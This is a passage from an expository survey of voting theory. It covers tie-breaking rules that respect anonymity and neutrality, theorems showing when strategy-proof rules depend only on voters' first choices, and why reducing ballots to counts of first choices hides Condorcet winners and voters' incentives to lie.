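A lottery satisfies all three axioms, because its probabilities depend only on the counts of first choices and stay with the alternatives when their names change. Losing support also never raises an alternative's chance of winning. For an election that must fill one seat, a lottery seems to be the smallest sacrifice, unless people refuse to let chance decide. A committee that can meet again may prefer to declare a tie and vote later.

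Researchers have also studied plurality with tie-breaking as a family of rules in its own right, for example in Saitoh's *Characterization of tie-breaking plurality rules* (2022) and Ozkes and Sanver's *Axiomatization of plurality refinements*.

One can also give up only part of an axiom. Bubboloni and Gori divide the voters into subcommittees and the alternatives into classes, and require equal treatment only within each group. They show that every rule with this weaker symmetry has a resolute refinement with the same symmetry if no whole number greater than 1 divides both the size of every subcommittee and the factorial of the size of the largest class. A resolute refinement always chooses exactly one of the original rule's winners.

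A committee with a chair always meets this condition, because the chair is a subcommittee of one. Any anonymous and neutral rule then has a resolute refinement that remains neutral and treats the ordinary members alike. If ten members form subcommittees of four and six, both sizes are divisible by 2, and no efficient, resolute and neutral rule treats members of the same subcommittee alike.

Distinguishing the chair is less helpful for getting a single winner from a tops-only rule. Suppose voter 1 is the chair in the example above. Swapping the names *a* and *b* leaves the chair's top and the other members' counts unchanged, so the rule can't elect *a* or *b* alone. A single winner must be *c*, which is not a plurality winner.

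Doğan and Giritligil (2022) keep anonymity, neutrality and a single winner by restricting the domain to the largest set of profiles on which the three are compatible. For a tops-only rule and three alternatives, this excludes only the profiles that give all three alternatives equal counts. If each voter's top is equally likely to be any of the three, the probability of such a profile is about 2.7 per cent for 30 voters and 0.28 per cent for 300. The restriction avoids the contradiction in theory, but an election office still needs a procedure for the excluded profiles.

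Another approach keeps all profiles but requires a single winner only where there is no obvious symmetry, for instance when no two pairwise margins are equal. Minimax meets this weaker requirement. However, Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* that no voting method can satisfy this requirement together with anonymity, neutrality and a condition against spoilers. That condition says that if *x* wins and a new candidate who loses to *x* head to head then enters, *x* must still be among the winners.

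### Breaking ties without breaking the axioms

Alphabetical tie-breaking violates neutrality in many cases where a fairer method could pick a single winner. Xia therefore looks for a tie-breaking method that preserves anonymity and neutrality at every profile where this is possible.

Xia calls a profile problematic for an anonymous and neutral rule that may return ties if none of the tied winners is a fixed point. At such a profile, no refinement that picks one of the tied winners can satisfy anonymity and neutrality. At every other profile, a refinement can elect a fixed point, and it is "most equitable" if it satisfies both axioms at all of these profiles. A most equitable refinement always exists, so satisfying the axioms at one of these profiles never requires violating them at another.

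One could construct it by choosing a representative from each group of relabelled profiles, but the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable. Xia's method finds the representative only when it needs one:

1. Rename the alternatives so that one of the most common rankings becomes *abc*…. If several renamings do this, use the one whose tally comes first in a fixed order.
2. Among the tied winners that are fixed points, choose the one whose new name comes first in the alphabet.
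3. Give that alternative its old name back and elect it.
4. If none of the tied winners is a fixed point, use a backup method such as alphabetical order.

The method checks at most one renaming per voter instead of all *m*! renamings, so it is practical even with many alternatives.

Under plurality, the ballots *cab*, *abc*, *abc*, *bac* and *bac* give a tie between *a* and *b*. The most common rankings are *abc* and *bac*, with two voters each. Keeping the names leaves voter 1's ballot as *cab*, while swapping *a* and *b* turns it into *cba*. The tally with *cab* comes first, so the names stay as they are and *a* wins. If voter 1's ballot is *cba* instead, the method swaps the names, and *b* wins because its new name is *a*. The procedure uses the alphabet, but it doesn't favour the alternative originally called *a*.

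The order in which one narrows down a tie can also matter. With the ballots *abc* and *cba*, Borda's rule gives all three alternatives 2 points. Ozkes and Sanver apply iterative plurality to the tied alternatives, which leaves *a* and *c*. Swapping these two names preserves the tally, so there is no fair way to choose between them. Xia's method elects *b*, the only alternative that the swap leaves fixed.

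When each ballot names only one candidate, the method can't improve on plurality. The tied plurality winners have equal counts, so none of them is a fixed point, and the backup method decides every tie.

An earlier paper by Xia, *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), examines how much better tie-breaking can be when it uses full rankings. In its model, an adversary chooses a probability distribution over rankings for each voter, and each voter's ballot is an independent draw from that distribution. Even in the worst case, the probability that a suitable rule violates anonymity or neutrality falls towards zero as the number of voters grows.

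With alphabetical order or a fixed voter as the tie-breaker, the probability falls in proportion to *n*^(−1/2) for many common rules. Another tie-breaker considers only the rankings whose number of voters no other ranking shares, and uses the most common of these. With it, the probability falls in proportion to *n*^(−*m*!/4). With four alternatives, ten times as many voters divide the first probability by about three and the second by a million. The result assumes that chance affects every voter's ballot, so it is more reassuring for a large electorate than for a committee whose members vote in fixed blocs.

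### The forced part and the arbitrary part

Feys studies ties in elections, chess tournaments and sports leagues within one theory. Given a ranking with ties and further data, such as the ballots or match results, Feys asks what the data can justify. Two tied alternatives belong to the same block if some renaming of the alternatives moves one to the other while leaving both the ranking and the data unchanged. No rule that ignores names can break a tie between members of the same block.

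Feys proves that every tie-breaking rule that returns a strict ranking and keeps the members of each block together is uniquely described by how it orders the members within each block and how it orders blocks that were tied with each other. The data determine the blocks, but the rule must add these orders.

In one of Feys's examples, two voters cast each of the ballots *abcd*, *bacd*, *abdc* and *badc*, and all four alternatives start out tied. Swapping *a* and *b* preserves the tally, as does swapping *c* and *d*, so the blocks are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. There are two ways to order each block and two ways to order the blocks, which gives eight rankings. Feys considers none of them "more honestly justified than the others".

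Neutrality doesn't settle the order of the blocks, but other axioms may. Here, all eight voters prefer both *a* and *b* to both *c* and *d*, so Pareto efficiency rules out the four rankings that put *c* and *d* first. The order within a block is arbitrary because nothing on the ballots distinguishes its members.

Feys also presents the impossibility as stronger than the theorems about *n* and *m*, because it holds for any numbers as long as the possible data include one symmetric case. In the voting example, the data may contain any number of ballots, including none, so a symmetric case is always possible. But a committee of five choosing among three alternatives knows how many ballots to expect. If all five members submit strict rankings, only the trivial renaming preserves the tally, and Feys's theorem doesn't apply. The arithmetic conditions matter because real committees often have a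 fixed size.

When the data for a tops-only rule consist only of the count vector, a renaming preserves the data exactly when it moves alternatives only within groups that have equal counts, so those groups are the blocks. Alternatives in a plurality tie are therefore always in the same block. Choosing a single winner among them requires something outside the counts, such as a coin toss, alphabetical order or the candidates' ages.

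## When strategy-proofness implies tops-onlyness

On many domains, every unanimous and strategy-proof resolute rule is tops-only. Tops-onlyness is hard to defend as a principle, because it discards what voters report about their lower choices, but on these domains anyone who wants to remove the incentive to lie must accept it. Weymark counts this among the main lessons of research on strategy-proofness.

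The result also makes strategy-proofness easier to check. On the universal domain, testing whether a voter can gain by lying means comparing the true ranking with *m*! − 1 false ones. Chatterji and Zeng (2018) point out in *On Random Social Choice Functions with the Tops-only Property* that only the *m* − 1 false tops matter under a tops-only rule. With ten alternatives, that is 9 comparisons instead of 3,628,799.

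### The universal domain

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more alternatives and the universal domain, every unanimous and strategy-proof resolute rule is a dictatorship. Dictatorships are tops-only, so strategy-proofness and unanimity together imply tops-onlyness here. But no dictatorship is anonymous when there are two or more voters, so none of these rules can be reduced to counts of first choices.

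For example, plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking is unanimous and anonymous, so it must be open to manipulation. A voter whose favourite cannot win can sometimes gain by voting for whichever of the two leaders they prefer.

Gibbard proved a milder theorem for lottery rules in 1977, again assuming that there are at least three alternatives and that voters may have any ranking. If a strategy-proof lottery rule elects with certainty any alternative that every voter ranks first, it must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule draws one voter at random, with a fixed probability *w*ᵢ for each voter *i*, and elects that voter's first choice.

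Anonymity gives every voter the same probability of being the dictator. Suppose voter *i* ranks *a* first and everyone else ranks *b* first, so *a* wins with probability *w*ᵢ. If *i* exchanges ballots with *j*, *a* wins with probability *w*ⱼ. Anonymity requires *w*ᵢ = *w*ⱼ, so every voter has probability 1/*n*, and an alternative with *k* first places wins with probability *k*/*n*. Unanimity, strategy-proofness and anonymity thus leave only the uniform random dictatorship, which is neutral and tops-only even though neither property was assumed.

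Without unanimity, a strategy-proof rule can depend on lower choices. One such rule for three alternatives draws a voter at random and elects their first choice with probability 2/3 and their second with probability 1/3. Voters gain nothing by lying, because a ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and a true ranking then gives the voter's preferred alternatives the higher probabilities. In the example with three ballots *abc* and two *bca*, the probabilities for *a*, *b* and *c* are 6/15, 7/15 and 2/15, in proportion to their Borda scores. But the rule violates unanimity, since *b* wins with probability 1/3 even if all five voters have *abc*.

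### Single-peaked preferences and medians

Restricting the domain makes anonymous resolute rules possible again. With the alternatives numbered along a line, a ranking with top *t* is single-peaked if it puts *x* above *y* whenever *t* ≤ *x* < *y* or *y* < *x* ≤ *t*. This condition applies only to alternatives on the same side of the top, so a voter whose top is 3 must prefer 4 to 5 but may rank 2 and 5 in either order.

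Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rules on this domain are those that elect the median of 2*n* − 1 points on the line, made up of the *n* voters' tops and *n* − 1 points fixed before the vote. Moulin considered only rules that depend on voters' tops alone, but later proofs by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, by Ching and by others showed that this restriction excludes no rule with these three properties.

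Suppose three voters have the tops 2, 3 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. There are two fixed points to choose.

| Fixed points | All five numbers in order | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 1, 2, **3**, 6, 7 | 3, the median top |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, **2**, 3, 6 | 2, the lowest top |
| 7 and 7 | 2, 3, **6**, 7, 7 | 6, the highest top |
| 4 and 4 | 2, 3, **4**, 4, 6 | 4, which is nobody's top |
| 1 and 4 | 1, 2, **3**, 4, 6 | 3 |

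With the fixed points at 1 and 7, the voter whose top is 6 would prefer a winner above 3. Reporting any number from 3 upwards leaves the winner at 3, and reporting 1 or 2 lowers it to 2. In general, a voter who misreports can only move the median away from their own top.

The fixed points determine how the rule settles extreme disagreements. The lower fixed point wins if two voters have top 1 and the third has top 7, and the higher one wins if one voter has top 1 and the other two have top 7. Different pairs of fixed points therefore give different rules, and there are 28 such rules for three voters on this scale.

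Gallo (2024), in *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, states Moulin's theorem without unanimity, with *n* + 1 fixed points. In the example, putting all four at 5 gives the rule that always elects 5. Unanimity requires one fixed point at the bottom of the line, so that 1 wins when everyone wants 1, and one at the top, so that the highest alternative wins when everyone wants it. Removing both leaves the median unchanged, so the rule can be stated with the remaining *n* − 1.

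Under all these rules, the count vector determines the winner. The winner is the lowest alternative *x* for which the total number of tops and fixed points at or below *x* is at least *n*. Full neutrality is impossible because most renamings of the alternatives turn some single-peaked ballots into ballots outside the domain.

### A general proof

For a long time each model needed its own proof that strategy-proofness implies tops-onlyness. Yves Sprumont complained in a 1995 survey that these proofs were "often quite complicated". Weymark found a method of proof that works for many models. It assumes that all voters have the same domain and that each voter has one favourite among the alternatives that can win. Weymark calls this favourite the voter's top.

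The main tool is the option set, which is the set of alternatives that the remaining voters can bring about once the other voters' ballots are fixed. Under the ordinary median rule for three voters, if two voters have tops 2 and 6, the third voter's option set is {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. If a rule is strategy-proof and only one voter remains, that voter always gets their favourite alternative in the option set, since otherwise they could gain by reporting a different ballot that brings it about. Several remaining voters also get their favourite in the option set if they agree on it.

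For single-peaked preferences, suppose the alternatives that can win form a stretch of the line without gaps. The proof then has four steps.

1. If the members of a group share the top *x*, the option set they leave doesn't depend on their lower rankings. Suppose it did, so that *y* drops out when one member changes only their lower ranking. Alternative *x* is still available, because it wins if everyone else also puts it first. Let *z* be the available alternative nearest to *y* on the way from *x* to *y*. Now suppose all the other voters have top *y* and like *z* best among what is still available. Then *y* wins before the change and *z* after it. The member who made the change has top *x* and prefers *z*, which is closer, so lying pays.
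2. The option set that a single voter leaves has no gaps. Suppose a voter with top 6 left 3 and 5 available but not 4. If all the others have top 4 and like 3 best among what is available, 3 wins. If they all have top 4 and like 5 best, 5 wins. By step 1, the others leave this voter the same option set in both cases, so it contains both 3 and 5. In the first case the voter therefore gets 3 when they could have had 5, which they prefer.
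3. The option set that any group leaves has no gaps either. Once one voter's ballot is fixed, what remains is a strategy-proof rule for the other *n* − 1 voters, and by step 2 its possible winners have no gaps. Applying step 2 to this smaller rule deals with a second voter, and so on.
4. Let one voter change their lower ranking but keep the top *t*. The others leave an option set without gaps. On such a set, all single-peaked rankings with top *t* have the same favourite, which is *t* if it is available and otherwise the nearest end of the set. The voter gets that favourite before and after the change, so the winner stays the same. Changing the voters' rankings one at a time gives tops-onlyness.

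Using the same proof strategy on another domain requires a replacement for "no gaps". If the set of possible winners has the new property, every option set must have it too, and a voter's top must determine their favourite in any set that has it. If voters may have any ranking, a strategy-proof rule with an option set such as {*b*, *c*} would not be tops-only, because *abc* and *acb* have the same top but different favourites in that set. Every option set must then contain either one alternative or all the possible winners. Weymark proves this for continuous preferences over infinitely many alternatives. Barberà and Bezalel Peleg had already shown that only dictatorships are strategy-proof in that setting if at least three alternatives can win.

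The assumption of a single favourite matters even for a dictatorship. If the dictator likes *x* and *y* equally and better than everything else, the rule must break the tie and may use other voters' lower rankings to do so. The assumption of a common domain excludes problems such as dividing a cake, where each person cares only about their own slice. Tops-only theorems exist for some of those problems, but they need other proofs.

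### Conditions on the domain

In *Tops-Only Domains*, Chatterji and Sen (2009) look for conditions on the domain under which every unanimous and strategy-proof resolute rule is tops-only. They assume that each alternative is ranked first in at least one permitted ranking.

Their condition for two voters, Property T, is easy to check. Two alternatives *x* and *z* are connected if some permitted ranking has *x* first and *z* second and another has *z* first and *x* second. Property T requires that, in every permitted ranking, each alternative below the top is connected to at least one above it. The universal domain has the property because all pairs are connected. The full single-peaked domain has it because each alternative is connected to its neighbour on the side of the voter's top.

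*A Sufficient Condition for the Tops-Only Property of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions* (Zeng, 2011) sets out the proof. Suppose voter 1's ranking *P* leaves *x* available to voter 2, and that *z* is connected to *x* and ranked above it in *P*.

- Then *P* also leaves *z* available. Otherwise a voter 2 with *z* first and *x* second would get *x*. Voter 1 could put *z* first too, and *z* would win by unanimity, which voter 1 prefers.
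- Any other ranking *P*′ that leaves *z* available leaves *x* available as well. Otherwise a voter 2 with *x* first and *z* second would get *x* if voter 1 reports *P* and *z* if voter 1 reports *P*′. A voter 1 whose true ranking is *P* would then report *P*′.

Now let *P* and *P*′ have the same top *a*, and let *x* be any alternative available under *P*. By Property T and the first fact, we can move from *x* up through *P*, one connected alternative at a time, until we reach *a*. By unanimity, *a* is also available under *P*′, and we can use the second fact to move back down to *x*, so *x* is available under *P*′ too. The same argument works in reverse, so voter 2 has the same option set under both rankings and picks the same favourite from it.

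Property T is sufficient but not necessary. Zeng gives a domain with five alternatives that lacks it and still forces tops-onlyness for two voters. Adding one ranking to that domain removes this guarantee, even though a larger domain gives voters more ways to lie and so makes strategy-proofness harder to satisfy. Zeng's example is a rule that elects voter 1's top unless that top is *e*, in which case it elects whichever of *d* and *e* voter 2 prefers. The rule is unanimous and strategy-proof on both domains because every ranking with *e* first has *d* second. In the original domain, only voters with top *e* prefer *e* to *d*, so voter 2's top determines which of the two is elected. The new ranking has *a* first and *e* second, while the others with *a* first put *d* above *e*, so the outcome can now depend on voter 2's lower choices.

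Chatterji and Zeng show that some domains force tops-onlyness on resolute rules but not on lottery rules, and they give two conditions that together are enough for lottery rules. The first, the Interior Property, requires that any permitted ranking can be turned into any other with the same top by swapping neighbouring alternatives, one pair at a time, without leaving the domain or changing the top.

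Strategy-proofness limits how the outcome can change when a voter swaps two adjacent alternatives, *x* and *y*, in their ranking. Every initial segment of the ranking, except the one that ends between *x* and *y*, contains the same alternatives before and after the swap. A strategy-proof lottery rule must give each of these unchanged segments the same total probability both times, since otherwise the voter could gain by lying under one of the two rankings. So the swap can only move probability between *x* and *y*. To prove tops-onlyness, we must still show that no probability moves when neither *x* nor *y* is the top.

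The second condition, the Exterior Property, concerns any two permitted rankings that have different tops but both place *x* above *y*. A chain of permitted rankings must lead from one to the other. At each step, it must be possible to split the alternatives into two blocks, one containing *x* and the other *y*, so that the rankings before and after the step put the same block entirely above the other. For instance, *abcd* and *badc* both place {*a*, *b*} above {*c*, *d*}, so a step between them is allowed when *x* is *a* and *y* is *c*.

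The universal and single-peaked domains satisfy both conditions, as does a version of the single-peaked domain for alternatives that differ in several dimensions. Chatterji and Zeng show that on this last domain, as on the universal domain, a strategy-proof lottery rule must be a random dictatorship if it never gives a Pareto-dominated alternative any chance of winning.

### An order hidden in a two-voter rule

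We can instead assume tops-onlyness and ask what a domain must look like for a good rule to exist. Suppose there are two voters and a rule that is anonymous, unanimous, tops-only and strategy-proof. Because the rule is tops-only, we can write *f*(*x*, *y*) for the winner when voter 1's top is *x* and voter 2's is *y*. *On Strategy-proofness and the Salience of Single-peakedness* (Chatterji and Massó, 2018) uses a relation that Anna Bogomolnaia introduced, in which *x* stands above *y* if *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x*.

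Unanimity gives *f*(*x*, *x*) = *x*, so every alternative stands above itself. Two different alternatives can't stand above each other, because if *x* stands above *y* and *y* above *x*, then *x* = *f*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*y*, *x*) = *y* by anonymity.

The median rule with one fixed point at 4 shows what the relation looks like. Since the median of 2, 3 and 4 is 3, alternative 3 stands above 2. Going up from either end of the scale leads to 4:

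1 → 2 → 3 → 4 ← 5 ← 6 ← 7

Neither 2 nor 6 stands above the other, because *f*(2, 6) = 4. The winner is the first alternative one reaches going up from both tops.

Chatterji and Massó need strategy-proofness and a rich domain to prove that the relation is always transitive. They call a domain rich if, whenever one of *x* and *y* stands above the other and *w* does not lie between them, some permitted ranking has *x* first and *y* above *w*, and another has *y* first and *x* above *w*.

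Suppose *x* stands above *y* and *y* above *z*, but *f*(*x*, *z*) is some *w* other than *x*. If *w* = *y*, then voter 2 with top *y* can get *y* against *x* by reporting *z*. Strategy-proofness requires that truthful reporting also give *y*, so *f*(*x*, *y*) = *y*, which contradicts the assumption that *x* stands above *y*. If *w* is a fourth alternative or *z* itself, the same reasoning gives *f*(*x*, *w*) = *w*, so *w* stands above *x* and does not lie between *x* and *y*. By richness, voter 1 can then rank *x* first and prefer *y* to *w*. When voter 2 has top *z*, voter 1 gets *w* by reporting truthfully and *y* by reporting *y*. This violates strategy-proofness, so *f*(*x*, *z*) must be *x*.

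Under the same conditions, the winner is always the lowest alternative that stands above both tops, as in the median example. For the rule to be strategy-proof with the fixed point at 4, a voter whose top is 2 must rank 2, 3 and 4 in that order and put 4 above 5, 6 and 7. The rest of the ranking is unrestricted, so 2–3–4–7–6–5–1 is acceptable although it is far from single-peaked.

### Semi-single-peaked domains

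Chatterji, Sanver and Sen (2010), in *On Domains that Admit Well-Behaved Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, prove a theorem of this kind with a richness condition that doesn't refer to the rule. They call two alternatives strongly connected if the domain contains two rankings that put them in the top two places in opposite orders and are otherwise identical. The condition, strong path-connectedness, requires a chain of strongly connected pairs between every two alternatives.

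If such a domain admits an anonymous, tops-only, unanimous and strategy-proof rule for an even number of voters, it must be semi-single-peaked. On a line, this means there is a threshold, such as 4 in the last example. In each ranking, alternatives get worse from the top towards the threshold, and everything beyond the threshold is worse than the threshold. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a taxpayer whose ideal rate is 10 per cent and whose threshold is 25 per cent. The taxpayer likes rates less and less from 10 up to 25 per cent and considers all higher rates worse than 25 per cent, but may rank those higher rates in any order.

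The proof begins by splitting the voters into two equal halves and having everyone in a half cast the same ballot, which gives a rule for two voters, one for each half. This rule is anonymous because exchanging the halves only permutes the original voters. It is also strategy-proof, because the members of a half can switch to a false ranking one at a time, and no single switch makes the outcome better for them. The halves must be equal, so the theorem covers only even numbers of voters.

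Now draw a graph that joins each strongly connected pair. Two facts about the two-voter rule show that the graph has no cycles.

- If *x* and *y* are strongly connected, *f*(*x*, *y*) is *x* or *y*. If a third alternative won, a voter with *x* first and *y* second would report *y* and get it by unanimity.
- If *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* and *y* is strongly connected to a third alternative *z*, then *f*(*x*, *z*) = *x*. Voter 2 can go from top *y* to top *z* by exchanging only their first two places. Neither of these is *x*, so the same alternatives are above *x* before and after the exchange. If the winner changed, voter 2 would prefer the new winner to *x* under both rankings or *x* to the new winner under both, and would lie in one of the two cases.

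Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* formed a triangle and *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a*. By the second fact, *a* also wins against *c*. Either *b* or *c* must win the contest between them. If *b* wins, the second fact makes *b* win against *a* too, which anonymity rules out because *a* wins that contest. If *c* wins, then *c* also wins against *a*, which is impossible for the same reason. The same argument works for longer cycles.

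On the universal domain, every pair of alternatives is strongly connected, so any three alternatives form a triangle. This gives a short proof of part of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, namely that for an even number of voters, no anonymous and tops-only rule is both unanimous and strategy-proof.

A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and it may have branches. Semi-single-peakedness extends to trees, with a threshold on every path. Conversely, every semi-single-peaked domain admits a rule with all four properties for any number of voters. On a line, the median with all *n* − 1 fixed points at the threshold is such a rule. The single-peaked rankings on a line or tree are exactly those that are semi-single-peaked for every position of the threshold, which is why the single-peaked domain allows so many fixed points.

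The theorem fails without the richness condition. Suppose two voters decide on two proposals, and each voter's view of one proposal doesn't depend on whether the other is adopted. The rule that adopts every proposal at least one voter wants has all four properties, but the domain is not semi-single-peaked on any tree. The theorem doesn't apply because no two alternatives in this domain are strongly connected. For example, if a voter's first choice is to reject both proposals and their second is to adopt only the first, swapping these two outcomes reverses their view of the first proposal, so it must also reverse their ranking of the other two outcomes.

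### A tops-only rule exists, but other rules do too

A semi-single-peaked domain always admits a tops-only rule with the other three properties, but it may also admit rules that use lower choices. The smallest example contains every ranking of three alternatives except *cab*, and is semi-single-peaked on the line *a*–*b*–*c* with the threshold at *a*. *Undominated rules with three alternatives in an almost unrestricted domain* (Berga, Moreno and Nicolò, 2021) takes the idea from the French presidential election of 2002, when hardly any supporters of Lionel Jospin (*c*) preferred Jean-Marie Le Pen (*a*) to Jacques Chirac (*b*).

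One rule elects the first alternative in the order *b*, *c*, *a* that no other alternative Pareto-dominates. It is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof on this domain, but it is not tops-only, because it can elect different alternatives at two profiles with the same tops.

| Ballots | Undominated alternatives | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| *abc*, *cba* | *a*, *b* and *c* | *b* |
| *acb*, *cba* | *a* and *c* | *c* |

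The rule is strategy-proof because the ranking *cab* is missing. In the first row, voter 2 wants *c* to win. If they could report *cab*, both ballots would place *a* above *b*, so *b* would drop out and *c* would win.

Berga and colleagues prove that only one rule on this domain is anonymous, tops-only and strategy-proof and lets every alternative win at some profile. It elects *a* if anyone ranks *a* first, otherwise *b* if anyone ranks *b* first, and otherwise *c*. Their proof starts with the reduction to counts of first choices. Tops-onlyness is a real restriction here, because it excludes the rule in the table. However, neither rule looks attractive. In the election that inspired the domain, a single first place would have been enough for the tops-only rule to elect Le Pen and for the other rule to elect Chirac.

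Chatterji and Zeng show how general this is in their classification of domains built on a line or tree. Widening a single-peaked domain to a semi-single-peaked one usually leaves only one anonymous, tops-only and strategy-proof rule, the one with all fixed points at the threshold, but it also allows strategy-proof rules that use lower choices. Among the non-dictatorial domains they study, only single-peaked domains and those they call hybrid force tops-onlyness. Hybrid domains are single-peaked near the ends of the line but allow almost any order in the middle, and they admit no anonymous rule of the required kind.

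### Other exceptions and an open question

The theorems assume unanimity or a similar condition on which alternatives can win. With an odd number of voters, majority voting between two fixed alternatives *a* and *b* is anonymous and strategy-proof even on the universal domain, but it is not tops-only if there is a third alternative. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, since only *a* and *b* can win. Moulin showed that the anonymous and strategy-proof rules for choosing between two alternatives are the quota rules, which elect *a* if at least *k* voters prefer it and *b* otherwise.

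On the single-dipped domain, tops-onlyness depends on unanimity as well as strategy-proofness. Single-dipped preferences suit decisions about where to put a landfill or a prison, where each person has a worst site on the line and prefers sites further from it on either side. Everyone's top is therefore one of the two ends. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026) recount in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* that a unanimous and strategy-proof resolute rule on the full single-dipped domain can elect only the two ends. A voter's top reveals which end they prefer, so such a rule is tops-only.

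Without unanimity, a strategy-proof rule need not be tops-only. With four sites and an odd number of residents, a majority vote between sites 1 and 3 is strategy-proof, but it depends on more than first choices. A resident whose top site is 4 and whose worst is 2 may have the ranking 4–3–1–2, which counts as a vote for site 3, or 4–1–3–2, which counts as a vote for site 1.

A railway station may attract some residents and disturb others. Gallo studies this case, assuming that the planner knows which voters have single-peaked preferences and which have single-dipped ones, and requires anonymity only within each group. The strategy-proof rules then have up to two steps. The first takes a median of the single-peaked voters' tops and fixed values, some of which may be pairs of neighbouring sites. If the median is a pair, a second vote decides between the two sites, and one of them wins only if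 enough voters in each group prefer it. These rules can need more information than the voters' tops, because a single-dipped voter with top 4 may prefer site 2 to site 3 or the reverse. If every voter may instead have any single-peaked or single-dipped ranking, all strategy-proof rules with more than two possible winners are dictatorial and therefore tops-only.

Whether the implication holds can also depend on which lies the rule must deter. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2026) considers voters who can lie only by swapping two neighbouring alternatives in their true ranking. A rule is locally strategy-proof if no voter can get a better outcome from such a swap. Suppose four alternatives lie on a circle, and the only allowed rankings are the eight that start at one alternative and go round in either direction. No two of these rankings differ by a single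 swap, so every rule is locally strategy-proof. This includes the rule that elects the voters' shared first choice if there is one and otherwise voter 1's second choice, which is unanimous but not tops-only. On the same domain, the only unanimous rules that are fully strategy-proof are dictatorships, which are tops-only.

Panda and colleagues find a condition met by every domain on which unanimity and local strategy-proofness force dictatorship. Swaps of adjacent alternatives must connect all the permitted rankings. From any ranking, it must also be possible to reach at least two different new tops by making swaps that keep the current top and then one that changes it. The universal domain meets this condition, but the single-peaked domain does not, because a voter whose top is 1 can change it only to 2.

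On every domain that meets Panda and colleagues' condition, every unanimous and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial and therefore tops-only. For locally strategy-proof rules, they can prove dictatorship only where unanimity and local strategy-proofness are already known to imply tops-onlyness. Whether this implication holds on all these domains was still open in October 2026. If it does, their condition identifies exactly the domains on which every unanimous and locally strategy-proof rule is dictatorial.

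## Where the reduction fails

An anonymous and tops-only rule picks the same winner for any two profiles with the same count vector, even if the voters' lower choices are quite different. Majority comparisons, Pareto dominance and the incentive to vote falsely all depend on these lower choices, which the count vector leaves out. Reducing profiles to counts in a proof can therefore preserve the winner but lead to false conclusions about how good that winner is.

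### Equal counts, different Condorcet winners

In Peter Fishburn's earlier example, the count vector is (34, 33, 33) and *b* is the Condorcet winner. Candidate *b* has 67 second places, 34 from the voters with *abc* and 33 from those with *cba*, although the figure is 57 in the passage that Goodin and List quote from Fishburn. In a second profile, which we can call the compromise profile, the supporters of *b* and *c* all put *a* second instead, and *a* is the Condorcet winner. The first choices are the same in both profiles, so no tops-only rule can elect the Condorcet winner in both.

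Other lower choices with the same first places lead to still other results.

| Profile | 34 voters | 33 voters | 33 voters | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishburn's | *abc* | *bca* | *cba* | *b*, by 66–34 over *a* and 67–33 over *c* |
| Compromise | *abc* | *bac* | *cab* | *a*, by 67–33 over both rivals |
| *c* as second choice | *acb* | *bca* | *cba* | *c*, by 66–34 over *a* and 67–33 over *b* |
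| Cycle | *abc* | *bca* | *cab* | none |

With these counts of first choices, any of the three alternatives can be the Condorcet winner, or there may be no Condorcet winner. A resolute tops-only rule must select the same alternative in every row, so it fails to select the Condorcet winner in at least two of the first three rows.

A proof can easily go wrong when it changes voters' lower rankings. Suppose it uses tops-onlyness to have all supporters of *b* and *c* rank *a* second. Under plurality, *a* wins after this change, so *a* also won before it. But *a* is the Condorcet winner only after the change, so the proof cannot assume this about the original profile.

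Eğecioğlu and Giritligil used simulation to estimate how often plurality elects the Condorcet winner. For nine voters and six alternatives, they generated 10,000 cases with a Condorcet winner, and plurality elected it, alone or in a tie, in 4,635 of them. With so few voters and so many alternatives, a few first places are often enough to win. The figure also depends on their choice to group profiles that differ only in labelling and draw each group with equal probability.

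### Incentives depend on the lower choices

Suppose a group uses plurality and breaks ties in reverse alphabetical order. In both Fishburn's profile and the compromise profile, *a* wins with 34 first places. If one of *c*'s supporters votes for *b* instead, *a* and *b* have 34 each and *b* wins the tie-break. This voter gains from the switch in Fishburn's profile, where their ranking is *cba*, but loses in the compromise profile, where it is *cab*.

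Each of the 66 voters who support *b* or *c* in Fishburn's profile can gain by voting for the other of the two, while in the compromise profile nobody can gain from a false vote. The two profiles have the same counts, so we cannot determine from the counts whether voters have a reason to lie. As Goodin and List point out, one cannot even state strategy-proofness if the only information is one name from each voter, because the condition compares outcomes by the voter's full ranking.

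A check of strategy-proofness must therefore consider every ranking that a voter with a given top might have. The check is simpler on the universal domain. Suppose a voter with top *t* votes truthfully and *w* wins, where *w* is not *t*. If the voter could elect a different alternative by voting for something else, the rule is not strategy-proof. This is because the universal domain includes a ranking with *t* first and *w* last, and a tops-only rule would still elect *w* if the voter had that ranking and voted truthfully. The voter would then prefer any other winner.

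A tops-only rule on the universal domain is thus strategy-proof exactly when a voter whose top is losing can never change the outcome. This test uses just the lists of tops, but it is valid only because the domain contains a ranking with *t* first and *w* last. On the single-peaked domain, the test would wrongly reject the ordinary median rule. In the earlier example with tops 2, 3 and 6, the voter with top 6 can lower the winner from 3 to 2, but no single-peaked ranking with top 6 puts 2 above 3.

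### Regret after the result

Most voters do not know how everyone else will vote, so theorists have also studied weaker conditions. *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez, 2022) considers a voter who knows the rule and learns only who won. The voter regrets telling the truth if some other ballot would have been at least as good in every case consistent with that result, and better in at least one.

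In Fishburn's profile, a voter with the ranking *cba* who sees *a* win will regret voting for *c*, because voting for *b* might have elected *b* and could not have led to anything worse than *a*. A voter with the ranking *cab* who sees *a* win has no such reason for regret, because voting for *b* might have replaced *a* with *b*, which this voter likes less.

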